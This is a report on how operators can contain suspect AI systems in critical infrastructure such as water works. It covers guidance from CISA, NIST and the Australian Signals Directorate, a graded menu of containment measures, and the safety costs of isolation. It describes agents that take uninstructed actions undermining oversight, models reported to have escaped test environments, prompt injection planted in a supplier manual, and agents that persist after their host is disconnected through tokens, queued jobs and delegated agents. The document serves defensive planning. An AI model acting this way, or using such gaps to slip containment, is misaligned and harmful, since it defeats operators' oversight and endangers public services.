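# Joint security, safety and operational decisions on containing AI systems in critical infrastructure

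## AI in critical infrastructure and the people responsible for it

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisations that provide services a population cannot easily do without, such as electricity, water, hospital care and transport. Many operators use AI to forecast demand or spot faults, and some let it act on the process directly. Suppose an AI system at a water works proposes pump settings and a shift supervisor accepts them. At two in the morning, a security analyst in another building gets an alarm that the server hosting the AI system has started sending data to an unrecognised address. On an office network, the analyst would disconnect the server and investigate afterwards. Here, the analyst does not know whether the pumps will run properly without it, and the supervisor does not know whether the last hour's settings were sound. The engineer, who is asleep at home, is the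 one who could tell them whether any of the works' safety protection relies on that server.

Security, safety and operations staff each know too little to make containment decisions alone. They first need to find out where the AI system sits in the plant and what it does there.

### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

The server is part of the works' operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, as opposed to office IT. OT includes building management, fire control and door-access systems as well as pumps and turbines, so a hospital has a good deal of OT even though it isn't an industrial site.

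The joint government guidance on AI in critical infrastructure is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and FBI collaborated, as did the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, five security and networking vendors and some Australian infrastructure operators also contributed. The guidance is voluntary and overrides no existing legal duty, so operators who follow it still have to comply with their sector's safety law.

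The agencies use a broad definition of AI from US statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. Read literally, it includes ladder logic, the rule-based programs that industrial controllers have long run. The agencies therefore concentrate on machine learning, large language models (LLMs) and AI agents, which are programs that can start actions on their own.

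CISA uses the Purdue model to show where AI systems are used in a plant. This common model groups devices and networks into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to business systems at the top.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models and for noticing deviations |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
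| 2, local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Site-level management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks | Business IT, analysis of OT data, autonomous cyber defence | LLMs and agents for workflow; analysis of behaviour across OT and IT |

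Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3 and LLMs to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the plant. The pump adviser at the water works would probably belong to level 3.

The level tells the analyst roughly which networks a suspect system touches, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the system goes offline. A level 1 controller might be balancing load, which an operator could do by hand for a while, or it might be keeping the process in a safe state. The levels are also becoming less separate. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI, and CISA warns that these features may need an internet connection to work. Closing an outside link at the top level could then stop a function at the bottom.

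### What the process loses when the AI system goes

CISA distinguishes passive AI systems, whose recommendations people can put through normal change management, from active ones that influence control directly. For decisions about containment, meaning any measure that limits what a suspect AI system can reach or do, it is more useful to classify systems by what the process would lose if they were suddenly removed. That may be advice to operators, direct control, a protective function or cyber defence. CISA's distinction leaves out the last two, which matter a great deal in these decisions.

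As described so far, the system at the water works only advises. If it becomes unavailable, the pumps keep their current settings and the supervisor chooses the next one. The guidance gives a similar fictional example, an AI system meant to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Losing that forecast for one night would do almost no harm. But staff can come to depend on a system's advice without any change to its software. If they rely on it heavily, they may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they may miss safety-related information whenever the AI misses it. If a supervisor has accepted every proposal for two years, the system may in practice be making the decisions.

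If the AI system sets the pump speeds itself, cutting it off leaves nothing in charge of them until a fallback takes over, which may be a simpler controller, a fixed setting or a person working by hand. Delay also matters most when AI has direct control, because OT processes can have strict timing requirements and a fault can grow before anyone in the control room notices it. CISA therefore advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to have a way back to traditional automation or manual operation.

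A protective function detects a hazard or brings the process to a safe state. At the water works, this could be a model that monitors chlorine readings and closes a valve when the dose drifts towards a harmful level. If the model is removed, water still flows and the screens look normal. The loss shows only when the dose goes wrong, which makes this the easiest role to remove by mistake.

The analyst at the water works cannot assume that the plant's safety protection is free of AI. The agencies' table lists keeping a known safe state among the uses of small predictive models in local controllers. Their broad definition of AI also includes a class of safety instrumented systems, the dedicated equipment that shuts a process down when it leaves its safe limits. The agencies say that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology (OT), but this is consistent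 with the table and the definition because the warning applies to LLMs and similarly unreliable AI.

Disconnecting an AI system used for cyber defence does not affect the physical process at first, but it removes a protection from the network, possibly while an intruder is inside. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its report on a 2024 workshop that infrastructure providers had relied for many years on AI-powered products to detect malicious activity. Agents that also respond to such activity are newer. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for planned US guidance, list agents for autonomous response to cyber incidents among the systems that infrastructure may use. Such an agent may be able to disconnect other equipment. If the agent itself comes under suspicion, the analyst has to consider both what it might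 disconnect and who will notice an attack once it is gone.

Some systems have two roles. The autonomous robots and vehicles in the concept note's list combine AI steering with redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers. Whether the AI steering can be shut off while the safety functions keep working depends on how the builder separated them. A product name such as "optimiser" does not establish a system's role. Under the guidance, operators should keep an inventory of their AI components and of the other components that rely on them. The second list is probably more valuable to an analyst responding to an alarm, because it records what else will stop if an AI component is shut down.

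### Security, functional safety and mission

Three people had a stake in the alarm at the water works, and each answers for something different.

The analyst is responsible for security, which CISA defines as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. The security authority is the person or team entitled to order cybersecurity measures, usually under the chief information security officer. That authority considers security to have failed as soon as an intruder has read, changed or blocked something, even if every pump is running normally. An intruder can move to the next machine within minutes, while finding out what they touched on the first may take days, so the authority is under pressure to cut connections before it knows what happened.

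The engineer is responsible for functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. ("Safety" on its own means functional safety here, as it does in the guidance.) Functional safety is meant to prevent death, injury, illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. A safety authority is the person or team responsible for it, and can forbid changes that weaken protection. Safety fails when protection is missing or does not work when a hazard occurs, which can happen without an attacker. In 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. A technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions, a problem reflected in the workshop report, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response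 Road Map*. The physics of the process determines how fast protection must act, which may be within seconds. Changes to the protection are slow because someone has to show that it still works afterwards.

The operational authority is whoever is running the process at the time, typically a control-room shift supervisor; in defence, the mission owner has a comparable say. The supervisor is responsible for the mission, which is the service the operator must deliver, stated as a target such as megawatts, litres a day or patients treated. The joint guidance does not define "mission", but neighbouring US documents use the term. In a draft announced in October in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST asks organisations to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. The mission fails when the service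 falls short of its target. A water works that has locked every account and closed every valve may be secure and safe but still fail to supply the town. How quickly the supervisor must act depends on how many hours of water the tanks hold and when people will get up and start using it.

These differences are easy to miss in a meeting because everybody uses the word "availability". In security, it means timely and reliable access to information and information systems. To a safety engineer, a protective function is available if it stands ready to act when the hazard arises. To a supervisor, availability means water in the pipes. The joint guidance uses the word for the service when discussing critical infrastructure, and for access to information when defining security. A single event can preserve availability in one sense and end it in another. When a protective function trips a pump because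 the pressure is too high, the protection was available but the service no longer is. When the analyst disconnects the AI server, access to an information system ends, and the water may or may not keep flowing.

So a promise to "preserve availability" during containment is close to meaningless until someone says which kind.

Ownership of the AI system often seems unclear. One participant in the CSET workshop called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives pass among themselves, and the report found that organisations struggled to distinguish AI safety from AI security. (AI safety, a looser idea than functional safety, concerns harm from the AI's own behaviour.) This evidence is workshop testimony, with no count of how many firms have the problem. The joint guidance says that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety and lists the stakeholders whom a governance structure should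 include, from the chief executive to the cybersecurity team. Neither statement settles which of the three people at the water works has the final say at two in the morning. They may also not have time to argue it out. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

### Why US documents say "super intelligence"

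Readers of current US guidance on these questions will find the term "super intelligence" (SI) where they might expect "artificial intelligence" (AI). The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to make this change in official communications, websites, reports and policy documents. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes the order's stated reason, that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

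Only the wording has changed. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that SI covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older regulations, contracts or other historical documents. Philosophers and AI researchers have generally used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but in a US federal document of late 2026 the term covers systems such as the pump adviser at the water works. The order also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI. No report of a proposal seems to have appeared by early December.

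Agencies have quickly adopted the new wording. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operator's controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the bodies that developed them included NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The practices are for developers who train and evaluate frontier models, not for infrastructure operators such as water works. A draft on attacks against machine learning, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, uses the term "Agentic SI Systems". The joint guidance of December 2025 predates the order and uses "AI". A search for either term alone will therefore miss part of the US material.

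### The profile that NIST has promised

NIST has also begun work on guidance for infrastructure operators. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note by Sheh and Stanley that proposes a "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure" profile. A NIST profile applies one of the agency's general frameworks to a particular setting. This one would apply the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for managing AI risks across a system's life, to critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors the profile is meant to serve.

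Several of the profile's planned contents apply directly to the water works. The profile is to reconcile the definitions of key terms used in AI, infrastructure and related fields, which would be useful for terms such as "availability". It is also to address the need for deterministic behaviour (the same input always giving the same response), graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. It should help operators state requirements that developers and suppliers can act on. The note does not specify who should decide when a security measure and a safety requirement conflict, but readers can raise the question because the note invites them to submit governance problems peculiar to AI in infrastructure.

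No draft of the profile appears to have come out by early December 2026. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators and suppliers to join a community of interest but gives no date for a draft. Version 1.0 of the parent document, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, is also under revision, according to NIST's page on it. The infrastructure profile is easy to confuse with NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a draft dated 16 December 2025 that Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes. That draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI, for organisations of every kind. It would help the analyst at the water works more than the supervisor or the engineer.

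## What can be cut off when an AI system is contained

The analyst at the water works has options between leaving the server connected and unplugging it. Most containment measures leave part of an AI system working, and some do not affect the process. The table lists nine measures from mildest to most severe. The times are rough and assume that the operator built and tested each control beforehand. For example, a plant whose software has no approval step cannot add one during an incident.

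| Measure | What it stops | How fast it works | What the process loses | Whether staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Nothing directly | At once, if the records exist | Nothing | Yes |
| Human approval of each action | Actions that the approver refuses | At once | Speed, and some of the approver's attention | Yes |
| Read-only access | Changes to settings and files | Seconds to minutes | Direct control by the AI system | Yes |
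| Removal of single tools | One kind of action | Seconds to minutes | The function that used the tool | Yes |
| Revocation of credentials | Whatever the AI system does under those credentials | Seconds, or hours where open sessions run on | That access, and the access of anyone who shares the credentials | Yes, by issuing new ones |
| Blocking of outbound traffic | Data leaving, and most contact with an outside controller | Seconds to minutes | Cloud models, remote support and outside data | Yes, but data already sent stays out |
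| Rollback to an earlier model | Faults that came with the newer version | Minutes to hours | The newer version's improvements, and service during the change | Yes, with a saved copy |
| Shutdown of the host | Every program on the machine | Seconds to minutes | Everything the machine did | Yes, except for the contents of its memory |
| Separation of the whole OT network | Traffic between OT and all other networks | Minutes to hours | Remote access, data exchange and automated work across the boundary | Yes, but slowly |

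Which restrictions are most severe depends on the AI system's role. The pump adviser only makes proposals, and the supervisor already approves each action, so read-only access would restrict it little further. If the AI system sets the pump speeds, read-only access removes it from control, just as switching off the host would, and the fallback has to take over. For a model that closes a valve when the chlorine dose drifts, even requiring human approval may be too severe, because the valve might then close too late.

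### What each measure does in practice

Closer monitoring only helps if the operator records every tool the agent used and under what authority. Security tools commonly raise alarms on the volume or speed of traffic, or on known attack patterns. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* points out that an agent can exceed its task without triggering any of these alarms. For example, a single well-formed command to lower the chlorine dose would look like any other command. SC Media recommends feeding the record of tool use and authority into the security tools analysts already use, since nobody is likely to watch a second console.

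Requiring human approval turns an agent's actions into proposals for a supervisor to accept or reject. This protects the process only to the extent that the supervisor can check the proposals, and a supervisor who has accepted every one for two years may not be able to check them well. Approval also takes time, since an agent that adjusts forty valves an hour would give the supervisor forty decisions an hour on top of the rest of the shift's work.

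With read-only access, the AI system still receives sensor data and gives advice but can no longer change settings. This restriction is suitable when the model's judgement is suspected to be faulty. It is much less useful in response to the alarm at the water works, because a system that can read all the data may still be able to send it elsewhere.

Removing one tool is a narrower measure. If an agent has misused its connection to the maintenance system, staff can withdraw that connection and keep the forecasts, but they need to be sure that no other tool reaches the same equipment. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) advises designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

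A credential is whatever an AI system presents to show that it may use a service, such as a password, key or token. Revoking it works on every machine that accepts it, including machines the analyst doesn't know about. Some services check the credential at each request, while others let an open session run until it expires. Revoking a credential also affects anyone else who uses it. If the pump adviser logs in with the supervisor's account, revoking that account locks the supervisor out as well. MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* quotes Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate, who advises giving each agent its own identity instead of letting it inherit a user's credentials.

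Blocking outbound traffic is the most direct response to the alarm, since the server is sending data to an address nobody recognises. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, which blocks all destinations except those listed, and a monitored gateway for traffic that has to leave. An allowlist would probably have blocked the unrecognised address from the start. Without one, the analyst can block that single address, which an intruder can easily change, or block all outbound traffic and lose access to any model the supplier runs in the cloud.

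Rolling back replaces the current model with an earlier version. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends this as an emergency option, along with disabling functions, moving to a safe mode and shutting down. A rollback does not fix a stolen password, a corrupted sensor feed or an intruder on the host, which would affect the old model too. Staff also need to keep the withdrawn version, or they will struggle to find out what was wrong with it.

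Shutting down the host stops every program on the machine, including those unrelated to AI. It also erases whatever existed only in memory, which may be the best evidence of what happened. In its instructions for quarantining an agent, AWS therefore includes capturing evidence in the same planned sequence as revoking credentials. It also tells customers to give every workflow that depends on the agent a safe fallback for when the agent is unavailable.

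### Why disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The two may run on different machines. Suppose the water works replaces its pump adviser with an agent that reads the database of past readings, opens work orders in a maintenance system and gets demand forecasts from a supplier's cloud service. If the analyst disconnects the server that hosts the agent, a crew will still go out to close a valve under a work order the agent opened an hour earlier, and a job it scheduled on the database will still run at four in the morning. If the agent passed part of its task to a second agent in the cloud, that second agent may still hold a valid token for the plant's remote gateway.

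ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says that isolating a single host may not prevent further unauthorised activity, because agents can reach many tools and connected services. Participants in NIST's May workshop discussed this problem, and NIST published their findings on 2 November as Internal Report (IR) 8621 (announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The report names "authorization-scoped containment" as an area that needs more attention.

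Containment by authorisation limits what the agent has permission to do, wherever it runs. Staff first list every identity under which the agent can act. They then withdraw or narrow the permissions of those identities at each service that accepts them, end any open sessions, and cancel queued jobs and any authority the agent has passed to others. Finally, they check that new requests fail. This method allows finer choices than disconnection. The water works could withdraw the agent's permission to open work orders but let it keep reading tank levels, so that the supervisor still gets the forecasts.

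Most of this work has to happen before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's customer incident response team, told the workshop that operators should catalogue each AI system's non-human identities, including service accounts, API keys (codes that let one program use another), delegation tokens, and the chains of trust between services. An analyst who knows of only four of an agent's five identities will revoke those four and may wrongly believe the agent is contained.

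The permissions must also be real limits. An instruction telling the agent to stay away from the dosing controls is not one, since the agent may ignore or misread it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* similarly argues that an order to stop is worth little while the agent can still use its tools. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles, under which an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the rules on what it may do should be separate from whatever it decides to try. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

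Some older industrial equipment has no permissions to revoke. The original version of Modbus, a protocol still common in plants, cannot check who sent a command, so a controller that uses it accepts commands from any machine that can reach it. The analyst has to block the network path instead. Revoking the agent's permissions also does little to stop a human intruder on the same server who has other passwords. Operators will often need to contain both the agent's identity and the server it runs on.

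IR 8621 reports what participants said and what NIST plans to work on next, including a task group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. It does not give a finished procedure for containing an AI system.

### When the AI system is the source of the incident

The analyst does not yet know why the server is sending data out. Someone may have broken into it, or the agent may have started sending data without anyone telling it to. US guidance now treats these as different kinds of incident.

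NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the controls that ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical equipment without authorisation, contacts outsiders, exploits a weakness left by human error or makes financial transactions it has no authority to make. They call an event a near-miss if it carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

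A cyberattack targets the AI system or its information. An agent that exceeds its limits may also cause a cybersecurity incident by breaking into someone else's system.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a supplier's maintenance manual, and the agent follows them. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that sends out pump data because of a line in a manual therefore falls into a different category from one that does so unprompted, even though both would set off the same alarm.

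Other failures belong to neither. For example, a pump adviser may recommend a damaging speed within its permitted range without having been attacked. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening slides for the May workshop, used a broader division that covers this case. It separated attacks on AI from "AI-induced incidents", in which the use or malfunction of AI causes harm, and listed operational failures in critical infrastructure among the malfunctions. NIST may divide its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, similarly. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

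CISA's most recent guidance, which Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, sets out defensive measures against attacks that outsiders carry out with AI. An operator searching for advice on "containment" could easily mistake it for guidance on the operator's own AI systems.

The cause of an incident affects which measures will last. If an intruder controls the server, staff can rebuild it, issue new credentials and perhaps keep the same model. If the agent acted uninstructed, the same model may repeat the behaviour on a clean server, so staff need to narrow its permissions or replace it. If the instructions came from a manual, staff have to find and remove it, because an earlier version of the model might well follow the same instructions. The analyst cannot tell these causes apart at two in the morning, but blocking outbound traffic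 and withdrawing permissions are useful first steps because they limit the damage in all three cases.

### Shutdown and evidence in the October practices

The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices on 16 October, after a summer in which several frontier AI companies said their models had escaped testing environments. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for developers, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. These could include a utility that leaves an agent running overnight.

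The agencies want each organisation to have a control policy that sets out in advance what to do in defined scenarios, with the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Organisations should also build a way to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, for near-misses as well as incidents. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. So an organisation could shut down an agent because it can't see what the agent is doing, even without any sign of misbehaviour.

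According to a law firm's summary of the response practices, published in the National Law Review, an organisation should automatically shut down the affected trajectories (the series of steps an agent takes in one run) when an incident starts. It should pause similar agents and investigate whether they took part or had the same control failure. It should then revoke any credentials the agent accessed and rebuild the environments it compromised. Finally, it should close the routes by which the activity could resume, such as hidden communication channels or planted code.

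The agencies also ask organisations to keep a good deal of evidence, to the extent that an investigation needs it:

- the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and intermediate versions of them;
- the environments in which the agent ran, with sandbox and network logs;
- actions and tool calls that the controls rejected;
- time-stamped logs that resist tampering and allow investigators to reconstruct the agent's steps and reasoning.

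Humans should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from outside the suspect model's family.

The list is long partly because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. Investigators who restart the pump adviser with the same data may never see the fault again, so the records from that night may be all they have. Rejected actions are easy to overlook, but they can show what the agent was trying to do before it succeeded. SC Media adds records of authority and delegation to the list, which show who allowed the agent to act and what it delegated. A water works that rents its model does not hold the weights, so it will need the supplier's help to preserve them.

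An infrastructure operator should be careful about copying the shutdown rules. An unnecessary shutdown in a test laboratory wastes some computing time, but a plant that stops an agent whenever its monitor fails could lose a pump controller because a log server broke. Under the rule "Pause similar agents", a utility that runs the same AI product at twelve pumping stations would lose all twelve at once.

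Pillai said at the event MeriTalk covered that analysts who investigate each alert by hand may be too slow to prevent disruption, and his company is developing an automated kill switch. For mission-critical systems, however, MeriTalk reports that organisations could keep human oversight so that false alarms do not cause needless shutdowns. Both positions are reasonable, and an operator can apply them to different measures. Automatically blocking an unknown outside address will rarely harm the process, but automatically shutting down a controller might. Saul suggests preparing one decision tree for containment, based on what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

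### Separating the whole OT network

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* advice of July 2026 explains how to carry out the most severe measure in the table, isolating vital operational technology from all other networks while a critical service continues. The advice addresses state-sponsored intruders and criminals, not misbehaving AI, but an operator would use the same isolation points for both.

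The directorate sets out six steps. First, the operator identifies its vital systems, the minimum it needs to deliver the service. Second, it identifies critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and sets a delivery target based on their needs, in megawatts or gallons of water a day. Third, it groups equipment by how critical it is and how exposed to threats. Fourth, it maps every connection to the vital systems, including cloud services, suppliers' remote access and links to other utilities. Fifth, it builds points at which it can break those connections. Sixth, it writes and tests an isolation plan.

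The second step is the most useful for the three people at the water works. If the local hospital and fire service need a certain number of litres a day, the supervisor can ask whether the isolated works would deliver that amount, which is easier to answer than whether isolation would be "disruptive". This amount may be well below normal output. In the 2025 version of its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to put critical services first, even if other services suffer in the short term.

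The plan should use graduated isolation, which cuts connections in set steps, each with a trigger agreed in advance. The directorate illustrates this with a five-stage plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The right-hand column below applies those stages to AI and is not part of the Australian advice.

| Stage | What the company cuts | What happens to its AI systems |
|---|---|---|
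| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | They keep running, but staff cannot adjust them from home |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from within the company's premises | Office staff on site cannot adjust them either |
| 3 | All connections between OT and other systems | Models in the cloud or business network lose plant data and any route to the equipment |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to the OT of peers, such as other grid companies | Forecasts that use the peers' data get worse |
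| 5 | Everything that still connects OT and vital systems to the outside | Models inside OT still run and can still reach the equipment |

Separating the OT network (the last row) contains an AI system that sits outside that network. The pump adviser sits inside it, at level 3, so after all five stages it could no longer send data to the unrecognised address but would still be advising the supervisor, or setting the pumps if it had direct control. The operator therefore has to combine separation with one of the smaller measures, such as read-only access or shutting down the host.

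The triggers belong in the company's incident response plan, and staff should keep a secure paper copy of the isolation plan in case they cannot open the electronic one. The early stages have few drawbacks, so an operator can reasonably set their triggers low. The directorate still insists on complete isolation as the target state, even for operators who hope never to go beyond stage 3.

Under the 2025 version, operators should be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. The 2026 advice is to plan for "an extended period" instead. Three months is a demanding goal for any plant that depends on a cloud model, since staff who can manage a fallback for one night may not be able to sustain it for that long.

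Both versions warn that isolation triggers manual processes. It also interrupts communication between systems, including with other utilities and with the bodies that schedule or dispatch power. Staff will have to handle by hand most of the exchanges that used to cross the boundary automatically, which can cause harm. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to work through these dependencies with the affected partners during planning.

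OT networks often share logon services, clocks, storage, backups or virtual-machine servers with the office network, and these dependencies can be hard to see. If the logon service sits on the office side, operators may find after separation that they cannot sign in to their control screens. The directorate distinguishes physical separation, in which OT shares no active equipment with other networks, from isolation, which is the ability to disconnect and keep operating. Disconnecting without physical separation is likely to have unexpected effects. The directorate therefore recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss what the others depend on.

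Some operators cannot isolate their systems completely because they need internet-facing systems, have widely scattered sites, or have safety requirements that rule it out. They are advised to strengthen the boundary, prepare to rebuild quickly, and consider specialised gateways. One such gateway, the data diode, passes data in only one direction. A waterworks could send tank levels through a diode to a cloud model and receive the model's advice by telephone, so the hardware would limit the model to read-only access. A badly deployed diode can harm operations, for example by dropping the replies that some equipment needs to communicate.

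Once the networks are separated, the directorate advises checking for forgotten or restored routes between them and regularly running tests that should fail if the isolation holds. Isolated systems miss software updates, and outside specialists see less of them. Staff who move data across on USB sticks may also transfer malicious code.

Isolation also does not reverse anything that happened before it. Settings that an intruder or an agent changed stay changed, and malicious code already in the system may still run later. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild vital systems completely from offline backups that the operator has tested and knows to be good.

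## How isolating an AI system can cause harm

The analyst at the water works can stop the data from leaving by shutting down the server. But the pumps, the chlorine dosing and the people in the control room may rely on that server, so losing it can also cause harm.

News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no obvious case in which the act of containing an AI system hurt people, damaged equipment or stopped a service, though a systematic search of incident records might find one. This is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because AI agents with direct control of physical processes are still new and many operators keep their incidents private. In *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), the control-system consultant Joe Weiss said the public knows about computer-related shutdowns at nuclear plants because the nuclear regulator documents every unusual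 event. He expected that other plants had had similar incidents.

The best available evidence comes from incidents in which ordinary computers restarted, failed or lost their network connection. None of these incidents involved isolating an AI system, but they are still useful because a controller that depends on another computer for data loses that data when the other computer becomes unavailable, whether or not that computer was running an AI model.

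### Losing a protective function

Suppose the model that closes a valve when the chlorine dose drifts runs on the same server as the pump adviser. Shutting down the server removes both, and nothing on the supervisor's screen changes. Safety engineers estimate the cost of such a loss with a short formula:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

A demand occurs when the process drifts towards harm and the protective function has to act. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the protective function fails to act when needed. The hazard rate is how often a demand occurs and the protective function fails to stop it.

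Suppose the chlorine dose drifts dangerously once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and the model misses one drift in ten. The hazard rate with the model is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year. Without the model, every drift gets through, so the rate is 0.2 a year. Isolating the model therefore raises the hazard rate by 0.18 a year for as long as the isolation lasts. A 72-hour isolation lasts 72/8,760 of a year, or about 0.0082, so it adds a risk of about 0.18 × 0.0082 = 0.0015.

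That is roughly 1 in 680, a risk many operators would accept to remove an intruder. One such isolation a year would raise the expected number of hazards by about 7 per cent. But the figure depends on assumptions that an incident can easily invalidate, as the table shows.

| What differs from the example | Added risk | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0015 | 1 in 680 |
| An intruder has already weakened the model, which now misses half of all drifts | 0.0008 | 1 in 1,200 |
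| Drifts come ten times as often during the incident | 0.015 | 1 in 68 |
| Twelve works lose the same model for 72 hours | 0.018 | 1 in 56 |
| The isolation lasts three months | 0.045 | 1 in 22 |

The demand rate is the least certain number. The average of 0.2 a year comes from ordinary years, but an intruder who can change the dosing settings can cause a drift on purpose. Isolating the system may also disturb the process, so demands could become more frequent while the protection is missing.

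A more accurate model would hardly change the result. If it missed only one drift in a hundred, the added risk would still be about 0.0016, because the figure depends almost entirely on how often drifts occur. If an attacker has completely disabled the model, removing it adds no risk, but the analyst is unlikely to know that when deciding whether to remove it.

Few operators will have a measured failure probability for an AI system. CISA advises them to know the conditions in which a model can fail and how many false positives and false negatives to expect. But a plant that sees one dangerous drift every five years would need 50 years of its own records to observe ten. Operators therefore have to estimate the probability from tests and simulations, and the agencies acknowledge that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in data.

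A hazard also does not always lead to an injury. If a separate chlorine alarm catches nine in ten of the drifts that get past the model, the added risk of overdosed water reaching a customer is a tenth of the figure in the table. This holds only if the alarm keeps working after the isolation, and an alarm on the same server would be cut off along with the model.

### Missing data that trips other equipment

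Many controllers use values that another computer calculates. When that computer goes offline, a controller may keep using the last value it received, substitute a default such as zero, or mark the value as bad and take a preset action.

Suppose an AI model estimates the level in a remote tank, and the pumps that draw from the tank stop when the level is too low, so that they don't run dry. If the analyst isolates the model by pulling a cable, the effect depends on how the controller handles the missing estimate. If it replaces the estimate with zero, the pumps stop while the tank is full, which interrupts the supply. If it keeps the last estimate, the pumps keep running as the tank empties, which can wreck them.

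Something similar seems to have shut down a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia on 7 March 2008. According to Krebs, an engineer installed an update on a computer in the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronize the data on the two systems. When the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. Safety systems treated the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours.

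The plant reported the shutdown the same day to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), however, records that the reactor really had lost its feedwater, the water that replaces what boils off. The reactor was at full power when it shut down automatically because the water level was low. The level fell to about 60 inches below the zero mark on the instruments, still roughly 90 inches above the top of the fuel. Emergency pumps started as the level fell and restored it.

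When the plant filed the notice, staff were still investigating why the feedwater had stopped. The two accounts could both be true if the reset data caused the controls to cut off the feedwater, but that is an inference. If Krebs's version is complete, a false signal shut down a plant that was working normally, and the main loss was two days of electricity. But if the reset caused the water level to fall, the missing data created a real hazard that the emergency systems had to handle. A spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, told Krebs that those systems worked as designed and that the plant was never in danger. Weiss put the cost of replacement power at about $1 million a day and added that every automatic shutdown puts demands on the safety systems.

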